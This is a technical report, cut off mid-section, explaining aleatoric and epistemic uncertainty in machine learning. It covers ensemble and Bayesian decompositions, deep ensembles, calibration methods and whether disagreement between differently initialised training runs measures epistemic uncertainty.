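# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in deep networks, and the part played by random initial weights

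## The two kinds of uncertainty and the randomness of training

In machine learning, a prediction can have two kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty arises because the same input can lead to different outcomes, so even a perfect model can give only probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing what those probabilities are. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. The tuning starts from random weights, and two networks with the same design and examples but different starting weights end up giving somewhat different predictions. Practitioners widely treat this difference as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but researchers disagree about whether it is one.

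Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty with two questions whose possible answers are head or tail. The first is how a coin will land, and the second is what the Swahili word "kichwa" means. A person who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but they have no comparable way to find out how the coin will land.

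Suppose a network estimates a patient's chance of having a disease from age and a blood test, and 30% of patients with a certain age and test result have it. An output of 30% for these patients is as good an estimate as those inputs allow, and the remaining uncertainty about whether a particular patient has the disease is aleatoric. Now suppose the network outputs the same 30% for a patient whose age is rare in its training data. The true figure might be 5% or 60%, and that uncertainty is epistemic.

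Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of p(y|x), the true distribution of outcomes y at input x. It would remain even for someone who knew this distribution exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of p(y|x). *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds in classifiers, makes the same distinction. Someone who knew p(y|x) would have no epistemic uncertainty at x, even if several classes had positive probability. For numerical outcomes, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of y given x and call everything else epistemic, including uncertainty from too little data, the wrong kind of model and poor training.

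### From risk analysis to machine learning

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces "aleatoric" to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. According to Gruber and colleagues, the terms first described two historical notions of probability, as a stable frequency and as a degree of belief. Risk analysts then adopted them for practical work. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in probability elicitation*, Hora (1996) discussed how to question experts about quantities that nobody can measure precisely, with hazardous-waste disposal as the main example. In Hora's view, whether an uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the goals of the risk assessment.

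In the same year, an assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a United States repository for nuclear waste, used this distinction. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* (Helton, Martell and Tierney, 2000) describes how the assessment treated the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The aleatory uncertainty concerned disruptions that might occur at the site over a regulatory period of 10,000 years. The epistemic uncertainty arose because the analysts could not determine the exact values of many inputs to their calculations.

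*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) makes explicit that the distinction depends on the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The paper also warns that the wrong label can do harm, since epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. If one of two beams from the same untested batch of steel is weak, the other is more likely to be weak too. Engineers still use the terms, though they find the two kinds hard to separate in practice. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the wind load on a building. The load is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from historical records, so their description of the randomness is itself epistemically uncertain.

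Machine learning researchers adopted the terms in the 2010s and used "epistemic" more narrowly. As Gruber and colleagues read Hora's work, epistemic uncertainty could come from lacking expert judgement, additional variables or the right type of model. Deep-learning researchers tended to assume that a large network can represent the truth, whatever it is, so only the right weights remained unknown, and more training data would help to find them. Gruber and colleagues reject the assumption about large networks because it presupposes that someone has measured every relevant feature without error.

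### Why the line moves with the features and the model

Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the effect of a missing feature with two classes of objects that overlap when plotted along a single feature. In the overlap, no classifier can do better than state probabilities. Adding a second feature may separate the classes completely, so that a model can learn a boundary where the data had looked noisy. This lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the input space is larger and a model needs more data to cover it.

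Gruber and colleagues put numbers on the effect with a standard identity. Let Z be a feature that nobody recorded. Then, averaging over the values Z can take at a given x,

Var(y|x) = average of Var(y|x,Z) + average of (E(y|x,Z) − E(y|x))²

where Var is the variance and E the mean. The first term is the noise that would remain after measuring Z. The second records how far the mean outcome moves with Z, and a model without Z can only treat it as noise. Suppose that half of all patients of a given age carry a gene variant, that their blood pressure averages 140 against 120 for the others, and that the variance within each group is 25. A model that lacks the gene sees a mean of 130 and a variance of 25 + 100 = 125. Four fifths of its "irreducible" noise would vanish with a genetic test. The identity holds only on average, though. At particular values of Z the true noise can be larger than the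 smaller model indicates, for instance where Z is the identity of a careless annotator.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can change without new measurements. In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel on earthquake hazards compared two ways of modelling the same region. One treats earthquakes as random events spread evenly over a zone. The other assumes an unknown number of faults, each with an unknown location, extent and state of stress. The total uncertainty about future earthquakes is about the same in both, but far more of it is epistemic in the second, more detailed model. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* observes that a chatbot can also change the split during a conversation, because a follow-up question changes the input from which it must answer.

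Not all randomness depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) accepts that a die roll is random only for models that ignore the die's motion, but it makes an exception for radioactive decay, because in standard quantum mechanics no further measurement could predict when an atom will decay.

The definitions given above settle most such cases by holding the features fixed. Uncertainty from an unrecorded gene counts as aleatoric, even if a laboratory could test for the gene. Uncertainty from an unsuitable type of model counts as epistemic, because p(y|x) does not depend on the choice of model. Some researchers think no such convention makes the two-way division adequate, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls it too simplistic for machine learning.

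### "Data uncertainty" and "model uncertainty"

Authors use each of two common phrases in incompatible ways. One is "data uncertainty", which Haußmann and colleagues, like many others, use as a synonym for aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce. Physicists who fit neural networks to the distribution of quarks and gluons inside the proton use it differently. They check their method on artificial data from a known law, at three levels that *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) sets out. Level 0 data are the exact values. Level 1 adds random noise once, as a real experiment would. At Level 2, the physicists make many copies of the Level 1 data, add fresh noise to each, and fit a network to every copy. In *Parton distributions for the LHC Run II* (2014), "data uncertainty" is the increase in the spread of the fits from Level 1 to Level 2, and *Nuclear Parton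 Distributions from Lepton-Nucleus Scattering* (2019) uses the phrase the same way. That increase is epistemic because it reflects how the fit would change if the measurements had come out differently. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use the phrase in a third sense, which covers errors and other defects in a dataset.

From here on, *data variability* means the differences between trained networks that result from drawing one finite training set rather than another of the same size. Noise in the outcomes contributes to data variability because it makes one training set differ from the next. A larger training set reduces data variability but not the noise in a new outcome.

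"Model uncertainty" has a wide and a narrow sense. Haußmann and colleagues use it for all epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it only for uncertainty about the choice of model class, the set of functions that training searches, and call the rest of epistemic uncertainty "approximation uncertainty". In their terms, a deep network has almost no model uncertainty because it can represent nearly any function, but its approximation uncertainty tends to be high where data are sparse. Saying that deep networks have little model uncertainty is therefore defensible in the narrow sense but badly misleading in the wide one. This report uses "epistemic uncertainty" for the whole and calls a wrong model class "a wrong model class".

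Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe aleatoric uncertainty as "statistical" and epistemic uncertainty as "systematic". Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) point out in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, that this can seem backwards to a physicist, for whom statistical uncertainty is the part that shrinks as an experiment collects more data.

### What happens in a training run

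A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and an offset, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The programmer must set the weights and offsets before training. The offsets can all start at zero, but the weights cannot all start equal. Two units in the same layer with the same incoming and outgoing weights compute the same number, so training gives them the same update at every step and they stay identical. A layer of a thousand such units could compute no more than a single unit could. Random initial weights prevent this by making the units different from the start.

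The scale of the initial weights also matters. They are usually drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and Duarte and colleagues explain why a fixed width works badly in deep networks. A unit with d inputs adds up d random terms, so the variance of its sum is d times the variance of one term. With a weight variance of 0.01, a layer with 1,000 inputs multiplies the variance of the signal by about ten, and a layer with 10 inputs divides it by about ten. Over many layers, these factors make the signals explode or die out, along with the corrections that training sends back through the network. Glorot initialization, a standard remedy, sets the variance of the weights to 1/d, which keeps the signal at roughly the same strength from layer to layer. The related He initialization changes the constant for units that output zero whenever their sum is negative.

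Training then lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the training examples. Gradient descent computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, called the gradient, and takes a small step the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Computing the gradient over all the examples at every step would be slow, so programmers usually shuffle the examples and divide them into small batches, taking one step per batch. The order of the batches is a second source of randomness, since each batch moves the weights in a slightly different direction. Training ends after a set number of passes through the data, or when the loss on held-out examples stops improving.

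Large networks can reach nearly the same low training loss with many different settings of the weights. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, illustrate this with an artificial task in which the correct output is zero for every training example. Setting all weights to zero would solve it perfectly, but gradient descent from random weights stops at another near-perfect solution close to where it started, so the trained network still depends partly on its initial weights. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes it as very unlikely that two training processes arrive at the same weights. However, networks with different weights can still make identical predictions. For example, swapping two units within a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves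 every prediction the same. Differences in weights therefore matter only insofar as they change the predictions, and in this report *disagreement* always refers to predictions.

Computers draw these random numbers from a generator that starts from a single number, the *seed*. A *run* is one complete training with one seed. The same seed in the same program yields the same initial weights, the same batches and the same random alterations of the training examples, if the program makes any. The results may still differ slightly, because computers round their arithmetic and parallel hardware can add numbers in a varying order. The seed normally doesn't determine which examples are in the training set. *Overcoming Labelled Data Scarcity for Defect Classification in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2025) reports training each model 50 times with different seeds and, in a separate experiment, training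 on 50 random divisions of the data into training and validation sets. Huang and colleagues call the differences that arise while the data stay fixed *procedural variability*. A new seed usually changes both the initial weights and the batch order, so comparing ordinary runs cannot show which of the two caused a difference.

Fakour and colleagues illustrate the value of several training runs with a network that reads handwritten digits and gives a probability of 0.3 to the digit 2. That output alone could reflect ambiguous handwriting or a poorly determined network. They infer that the figure is reliable if ten networks trained from different initial weights all return 0.3. If the ten answers ranged from 0.05 to 0.9, the natural conclusion would be that training had not determined the probability. The engineering tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design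 and Health Prognostics* (2023) attributes the spread to random initial weights and batches, which lead the runs to different local optima, each a different function that fits the data.

That account explains why the runs differ, but not whether a larger difference means the predictions are further from the truth, since ten networks can agree and all be wrong. Disagreement between runs might reflect the range of explanations that fit the data. It might instead be noise from the training procedure, which averaging would remove and which would not show how a different training set would have changed the predictions. Or it might add little to what one network's output already shows.

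## Estimating both kinds from several networks

Most researchers use the same method to quantify the differences between training runs, even when they disagree about what the differences mean. Each network predicts a probability distribution over outcomes for an input. Researchers estimate aleatoric uncertainty from the average spread within these distributions, and epistemic uncertainty from how much the distributions differ from one another. The formulas for numerical outcomes, such as a temperature, differ from those for classes, such as "ill" and "healthy".

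### Numerical outcomes

A basic regression network outputs one number, and training minimises the squared gap between that number and the observed outcome. Such a network gives no estimate of the noise. The usual remedy is a second output, so that the network gives a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input. Together they describe a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, over possible outcomes. For an example with outcome y, training then minimises

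loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

Up to a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the bell curve gives to y. The second term penalises errors, but less where the predicted variance is large. The first term penalises large variances, so the network can't minimise the loss by predicting an enormous variance everywhere. If the error is 2, variances of 1, 4 and 16 give losses of 2.00, 1.19 and 1.51, and the loss is lowest when the variance is 4, the squared error. Since similar inputs receive similar variances, the network learns roughly the average squared error in each region of the data.

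That average equals the noise only if the predicted means are right. As *JUCAL* notes, when the models in an ensemble are too simple for the problem, the aleatoric estimate includes part of their approximation error. The average can also be too low, because the Gaussian loss tends to underestimate the variance, according to *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, 2022). A modified version of this loss, β-NLL, reduces the problem by giving more weight to examples with a large predicted variance.

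Now suppose that M networks each predict a mean and a variance for the same input. To combine them, imagine picking one network at random and drawing an outcome from its bell curve. The mean of the result is the average of the M means. For a single curve, the average of y² is σ² + μ², so the variance of the combined distribution is

total = average of (σ² + μ²) − (average of μ)²

= average of σ² + [average of μ² − (average of μ)²]

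= average predicted variance + variance of the predicted means

This is the law of total variance, which the previous section used to separate out the effect of an unrecorded gene. Here the choice of network takes the place of the gene. The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose three networks predict means of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 with variances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The average variance is 0.50. The average mean is 2.4, and the squared distances from it are 0.16, 0 and 0.16, which average 0.107. The total variance is therefore 0.607, of which about 18% is epistemic. Dividing the sum of squares by two instead of three, as statisticians often do for small samples, would raise the epistemic figure to 0.16, so an estimate from only three networks is rough.

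*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* shows where the second term comes from with a linear model, y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + noise. Bayesian statisticians describe what the data reveal about the weights θ₁ and θ₂ by a probability distribution called the posterior. If the posterior gives the weights standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation r, the variance of a new outcome is

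σ² + s₁²x₁² + s₂²x₂² + 2r·s₁s₂x₁x₂

The first term is the noise. The others come from not knowing the weights, and they typically grow as the inputs get larger, because an error in a slope then changes the prediction more. Noisier training data leave a wider posterior, so *JUCAL* lists lower noise among the things that reduce both kinds of uncertainty. The tutorial's statement that the noise is unrelated to the epistemic part is true only once the posterior is fixed.

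### Classes

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The usual measure of how uncertain these probabilities are is their entropy,

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where the sum runs over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class has probability one and highest when all classes are equally likely. For two classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.693, in units called nats.

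The total uncertainty of an ensemble is the entropy of its averaged probabilities, p̄. The aleatoric estimate is the average of the members' own entropies, and the epistemic estimate is what remains:

H(p̄) = average of H(p) + mutual information

To see what the remainder measures, note that p̄ₖ is the average of the members' pₖ. The total entropy −Σ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ is therefore the average over members of −Σ pₖ log p̄ₖ. Subtracting the average entropy leaves the average over members of

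Σ pₖ log (pₖ / p̄ₖ)

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one member's probabilities lie from the ensemble's average. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical, so the epistemic estimate is zero exactly when all members agree. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the identity as a classical result of information theory that machine learning has widely adopted.

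In one ensemble of two networks, both members give class A a probability of 50%. In another, one member gives it 90% and the other 10%. Both ensembles average to 50%, so both have a total entropy of 0.693 nats. Each member of the first ensemble also has an entropy of 0.693, so the epistemic part is zero. Each member of the second has an entropy of only 0.325, which leaves an epistemic part of 0.368. *JUCAL* compares the first case to several doctors who all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, and the second to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses.

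In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) derived both the variance split and the entropy split for Bayesian networks, which hold a distribution over their weights. They also interpreted mutual information as the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights from observing the outcome at a given input. A researcher who can take only a few more measurements should therefore take them where mutual information is highest.

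Depeweg and colleagues tested this by using networks to select their own additional training data over 150 rounds. In one of three artificial tasks, the networks predicted the motion of a canoe-like agent with irregular noise. Selecting data by mutual information gave an average test log-likelihood of 1.18 on this task, compared with 0.57 when selecting by total entropy (higher is better). The advantage was smaller on a second task and negligible on the third, where total and epistemic uncertainty rose in the same places.

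Variance also works for classes if each class is treated as a yes-or-no outcome. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, developed this version. For one class with predicted probability p,

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

where the terms are again total, aleatoric and epistemic. Adding them up over the classes gives a figure for the whole prediction. Keeping them apart helps when mistakes have unequal costs, for instance when a doctor mainly needs to know how uncertain the model is about one dangerous subtype of a disease. The table gives both versions for four pairs of members, with the variance for class A only.

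| Probability of class A | Entropy: total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Variance: total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 80% and 100% | 0.325 | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

In the last two rows, the members are 20 percentage points apart and the variance is the same, but mutual information is almost four times as large when the probabilities are near 100%. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) explains this by expanding the entropy to second order around the average prediction, which makes mutual information roughly half the sum, over classes, of the variance of pₖ divided by p̄ₖ. Disagreement about a class with a low average probability therefore adds more to mutual information. Sale and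 colleagues consider this a defect because they think shifting all predictions by the same amount should not change epistemic uncertainty.

Critics of mutual information also object that it is highest when each member gives all its probability to a different class. They argue that such predictions suggest the outcome has no noise, so complete ignorance should score higher. *JUCAL* replies that the predictions usually aren't good evidence of this, because common networks tend to give extreme probabilities far from the training data, whatever the truth. Both situations should therefore count as high epistemic uncertainty. The same objection applies to variance, which is 0.25 for two members at 0% and 100% but only 0.083 for predictions spread evenly between those limits.

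### The deep ensemble recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the procedure that most later work follows. Researchers had long averaged networks to improve accuracy, and a common rule of thumb took the variance of their single-number predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The paper combined averaging with networks that each output a full distribution:

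1. Choose a loss that is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that no prediction does better on average than the true distribution. The Gaussian loss above qualifies, and so does the standard loss for classifiers, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.
2. Give several networks of the same design different random initial weights. The paper recommends five networks.
3. Train each one separately on the whole training set, in a different random order.
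4. Average the predicted probabilities with equal weights, or combine the means and variances with the formula for numerical outcomes.

The method also has an optional step, adversarial training, which adds a copy of each training example shifted slightly in a direction that raises the loss. This step helped on some datasets.

The third step differs from bagging, an older technique that trains each model on a random resample of the data. A resample repeats some examples, so it includes only about 63% of the distinct examples on average. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, so their members differ only in initial weights and data order. A deep ensemble therefore shows procedural variability directly, but it cannot measure data variability because every member trains on the same data set.

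The first tests used small networks on ten regression datasets. Deep ensembles matched or beat two rival methods, Monte Carlo dropout and probabilistic backpropagation, on negative log-likelihood, a measure that penalizes confident errors (lower is better). On data about the energy use of buildings, the ensembles scored 1.38, against 1.99 for dropout. Their average error was sometimes larger, as on the same dataset, where it was 2.09 against 1.66 for dropout. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute this to training the networks for good probabilities rather than the smallest squared error.

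On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a single network chose the wrong class for 22.2% of images. The error rate fell to 19.1% with five networks and 18.7% with ten, so nearly nine tenths of the improvement came from the first five. The negative log-likelihood fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten.

In another of the paper's experiments, networks trained on handwritten digits were shown letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction rose with the number of ensemble members, and faster than with dropout, which remained confident about some letters. Disagreement was lowest for "I", which looks like a 1, and higher for letters that look unlike any digit. These results made deep ensembles a standard baseline. However, nearly all the measurements concerned the accuracy or total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The evidence about disagreement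 came from looking at example images, so the paper does not establish that disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty.

### Other sources of spread

Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one, so researchers have developed several methods for getting a spread of predictions from a single network. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. *Monte Carlo dropout* continues this after training, so repeated predictions for the same input differ. *Approximate Bayesian networks* learn a distribution for the weights, often a mean and a width for each one, and draw new weights for every prediction. With both methods, the formulas for ensembles apply to the repeated predictions. *Evidential networks* output the parameters of a distribution over the class probabilities in one pass, without repeated predictions. *Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*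 (2023) splits the variance of that distribution into aleatoric and epistemic parts for each class.

The estimates can depend considerably on the method. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori trained networks on a wavy curve whose noise grows with x, for x from 0 to 10, and tested them on x up to 15. Dropout gave too much epistemic uncertainty inside the training range. Outside that range, ensembles gave little epistemic uncertainty with the Gaussian loss and more with β-NLL. The ensembles' aleatoric estimate stayed flat beyond 10, although the true noise keeps growing there.

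In a second test, the networks classified photographs of faces by emotion, a task on which human annotators often disagree. Flipout, a way of training approximate Bayesian networks, gave zero epistemic uncertainty for every ambiguous photograph that Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori examined, which they regard as an anomaly. The ensemble was the most accurate, at 77.8% against 74.8% for a single network, and they consider ensembles the best method overall for telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Still, the two estimates influenced each other in ways the theory does not predict, which a later section discusses.

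### Weather and climate in a simplified atmosphere

In *Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty quantification in weather and climate models* (2026), Mansfield and Christensen used an approximate Bayesian network to show that the more important kind of uncertainty can depend on how far ahead the forecast is made. They worked with the Lorenz 1996 system, a set of equations that imitates the chaotic behaviour of the atmosphere. It has eight large-scale variables arranged in a ring, each connected to 32 small, fast ones. Real weather models cannot compute every small process, such as the motion inside a cloud, so they estimate its effect from the large-scale state. Mansfield and Christensen trained a small network on 800 examples to make the same kind of estimate. The aleatoric uncertainty is the noise in this effect, which arises because many small-scale states are compatible with one large-scale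 value. The epistemic uncertainty is about the network's weights.

They then ran the simplified atmosphere with random draws from the noise, from the weights, or from both. For weather, they made 50 forecasts from each of 100 starting states. The forecasts spread almost equally whether they included the noise alone or both sources, so the epistemic part was small enough to ignore. The spread matched the actual errors only when the noise persisted from one time step to the next. With fresh noise at every step, the forecasts were overconfident.

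The climate simulations covered the equivalent of about 14 years. The system alternates between a pattern with one wave around the ring and a pattern with two, and Mansfield and Christensen measured how much time it spent in each. Over such a long period the noise largely averaged out, so the results of simulations with noise alone clustered tightly, but around a wrong value. When each simulation instead kept one set of weights throughout, the results ranged widely enough to include the true value, but some simulations stayed in one pattern for unrealistically long periods. Adding noise helped them switch. After a change in the external forcing, which stands in for climate change, simulations with noise alone could miss the true value, while the range from those with varied weights included it.

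Mansfield and Christensen also reduced the epistemic part by keeping only the sets of weights whose simulations had matched the truth after about three years. At 14 years, the remaining simulations had a much narrower range, centred on the true value.

The importance of epistemic uncertainty depended on the question even at this time-scale. For the overall distribution of the large-scale variables, no way of sampling the uncertainties clearly improved on an ordinary network with fixed weights. Some of the estimated epistemic uncertainty may also come from the approximate method used to compute the posterior rather than from a lack of data. A larger training set did not reduce the estimate significantly, though more data should, and a more exact method gave a lower figure.

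### Adjusting the two kinds together

An ensemble's predicted probabilities often don't match how often the classes occur, so they need correction. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. This makes all the predictions more confident or all of them less confident, so it cannot correct both errors when an ensemble overestimates aleatoric uncertainty where data are plentiful and underestimates epistemic uncertainty where data are scarce.

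*JUCAL* (2026) uses two numbers instead. It replaces each member's logits with

[average logits + c₂ × (member's logits − average logits)] / c₁

and then applies softmax and averages the members as usual. Raising c₁ makes each member less certain, which mainly increases the aleatoric estimate. Raising c₂ moves the members further apart, which mainly increases the epistemic estimate. The method tries many pairs of values and keeps the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out data.

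Suppose there are two classes and two members, and the logit for the first class exceeds the logit for the second by 1 in one member and by 3 in the other. Their average probability for the first class is 84%. Setting c₂ to 2 changes the differences to 0 and 4 and lowers the average to 74%. If the differences were 1.9 and 2.1, the same change would leave the average at 88%. The adjustment therefore mostly affects inputs on which the members already disagree.

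The main tests used twelve text-classification datasets, six full-sized and six reduced to a tenth of the data, with ensembles of 5 and 50 fine-tuned language models. Compared with the best existing corrections, *JUCAL* lowered the negative log-likelihood by up to 15%. Its predictions also needed to list up to 20% fewer classes to include the right one with high confidence, typically 99%. On most datasets, five models with *JUCAL* did better than 50 with temperature scaling, and needed about a tenth of the computation to run. Further tests covered image classifiers.

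The paper also checked whether the two estimates respond to more data as they should. When the training set grew from the reduced to the full size, the epistemic estimate fell on all six tasks with 50 members and on five of the six with five members. The aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend. These results are good evidence that disagreement between members can track a shortage of data, but they are of little use for judging the effect of initial weights. A search procedure had assembled the text ensembles from a pool of models of different designs, with between 17 million and 770 million parameters, so their members differed in much more than their initial weights.

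### Estimates from a single trained network

Few users of large language models can train even a second copy. Monte Carlo dropout suits only networks trained with dropout, and many language models are trained without it. Evidential methods require retraining with a different loss. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) proposes an estimate that needs only one unmodified model.

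They begin with the probability p that the model gives to an answer. For weights θ close to the trained weights θ*, a straight-line approximation gives

p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + g · (θ − θ*)

where the gradient g records how much p changes with each weight. If the uncertainty about the weights has covariance matrix Σ, the variance of p is approximately gᵀΣg. Nobody can compute Σ exactly for a large model. Grünefeld and colleagues assume that every weight is equally uncertain and independent of the others, which reduces the epistemic estimate to the sum of the squared entries of g, up to an unknown constant. The aleatoric estimate is p(1 − p), as in the variance formula for classes.

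Treating all weights alike is a drastic assumption, but estimating Σ from data has problems too. The original training data for language models are usually unavailable, and an estimate from substitute data makes the model look more certain about the topics those data cover. In a test with newsgroup messages, treating all weights alike ranked inputs more accurately than estimating Σ from any single group of topics.

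On classification problems small enough for the posterior to be computed by slow random sampling, the epistemic estimate ranked inputs similarly to the reference values, with rank correlations from 0.44 to 0.99. Agreement was poor for medium-sized networks but recovered to 0.87 at about a million parameters. For numerical outcomes, the method did worse than an established approximation that estimates Σ.

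Grünefeld and colleagues then tested whether the estimates could identify wrong answers from four language models. They scored each method by how often it ranked a correct answer as less uncertain than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.50. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the combined aleatoric and epistemic estimates scored 0.63, against 0.55 for asking the model to judge its own answer. On the factual questions of TriviaQA, asking the model scored 0.69, the combined estimates 0.61, and the epistemic estimate alone only 0.52. A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence, and small changes to its weights then hardly affect the answer. The method ran 46 to 107 times faster than the alternatives, but the results varied so much between models that Grünefeld and colleagues advise against relying on it for individual answers.

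The unknown constant leaves the ranking of inputs within one model unchanged, but it prevents comparisons between models and makes the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty meaningless. The estimate describes only how a prediction responds to small changes around one set of trained weights, so it does not measure disagreement between runs.

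## The view that initial weights sample plausible explanations of the data

The usual reason for treating disagreement between runs as epistemic uncertainty is Bayesian. Many functions fit a finite training set about equally well, so the data don't justify trusting only one of them. On this view, epistemic uncertainty is the spread of predictions over all the plausible functions. Training from different initial weights produces different functions, so a few runs give a rough estimate of that spread.

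### Averaging over explanations

A Bayesian statistician starts with a prior, a distribution over the weights that does not depend on the data. Multiplying the prior probability of each setting of the weights by the probability it gives to the training data, and rescaling, gives the posterior. To make a prediction, the statistician uses every setting at once:

p(y|x, data) = sum over all w of p(y|x, w) × p(w|data)

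This is Bayesian model averaging. Suppose only three explanations of some medical data are plausible, with posterior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Under these explanations, a patient has a 90%, 60% and 10% chance of having a disease, respectively. The averaged prediction is 45% + 18% + 2% = 65%. The epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the three predictions around this average, weighted by the posterior probabilities, which is 0.093.

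For a real network, the sum is an integral over millions of dimensions that nobody can compute. Ordinary training in effect replaces the posterior with a single point. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes a deep ensemble as replacing it with several equally weighted points, each at a local maximum of the posterior.

In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue that these few weight settings are well chosen. Only predictions enter the average, so two settings that produce nearly the same function are redundant, however probable both are. Many approximate Bayesian networks describe a single *basin*, the region from which gradient descent leads to one solution, and predictions may vary little within it. A new training run usually ends in another basin and adds a different function. Five settings from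 different basins can therefore estimate the average better than a detailed description of one basin, even if they represent each basin only crudely.

Wilson and Izmailov also distinguish deep ensembles from methods that combine models to make a richer one. Bayesian averaging assumes that one explanation is correct and averages only because the data can't yet identify it. As data accumulate, the posterior should narrow to that explanation. They expect a deep ensemble to narrow in the same way, because its members share a design and a training objective. If so, disagreement among the members would shrink with more data, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should.

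### Independent runs reach different functions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether different training runs find different functions. They trained three image networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and the networks reached test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. They also made some of the measurements on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ImageNet. They compared finished networks as well as checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at intervals during one run.

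The weights from two runs were almost orthogonal, meaning that the cosine of the angle between the two lists was close to zero. This proves little by itself, since long lists of independent random numbers are nearly always close to orthogonal. The predictions are better evidence, because checkpoints from the same run gave mostly the same answers on test images, while networks from different runs disagreed much more often. Both the initial weights and the order of the data contributed to the disagreement between runs, but the initial weights contributed more.

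Fort and colleagues then made variants of single trained networks, imitating common Bayesian approximations. They moved the weights in random directions, applied dropout, or drew new weights from a bell curve fitted to the weights from the last steps of training. One version, the diagonal Gaussian, varied every weight independently, and another kept the main correlations between weights. Some variants had weights far from the original network's but made similar predictions.

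Damaging a network also makes it disagree with the original, so disagreement has to be judged together with accuracy. The *diversity–accuracy plot* does this. Each point is a network, placed by its accuracy and by the share of test images on which it and a reference network choose different classes, divided by its own error rate. Two curves serve as limits. If the reference has accuracy a*, the other network has accuracy a, there are C classes, and the two make unrelated errors, the share of differing answers is

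(1 − a*)a + (1 − a)a* + (1 − a*)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

If the other network merely copies the reference and changes some answers at random, the share is

(C − 1)(a* − a)/(Ca* − 1)

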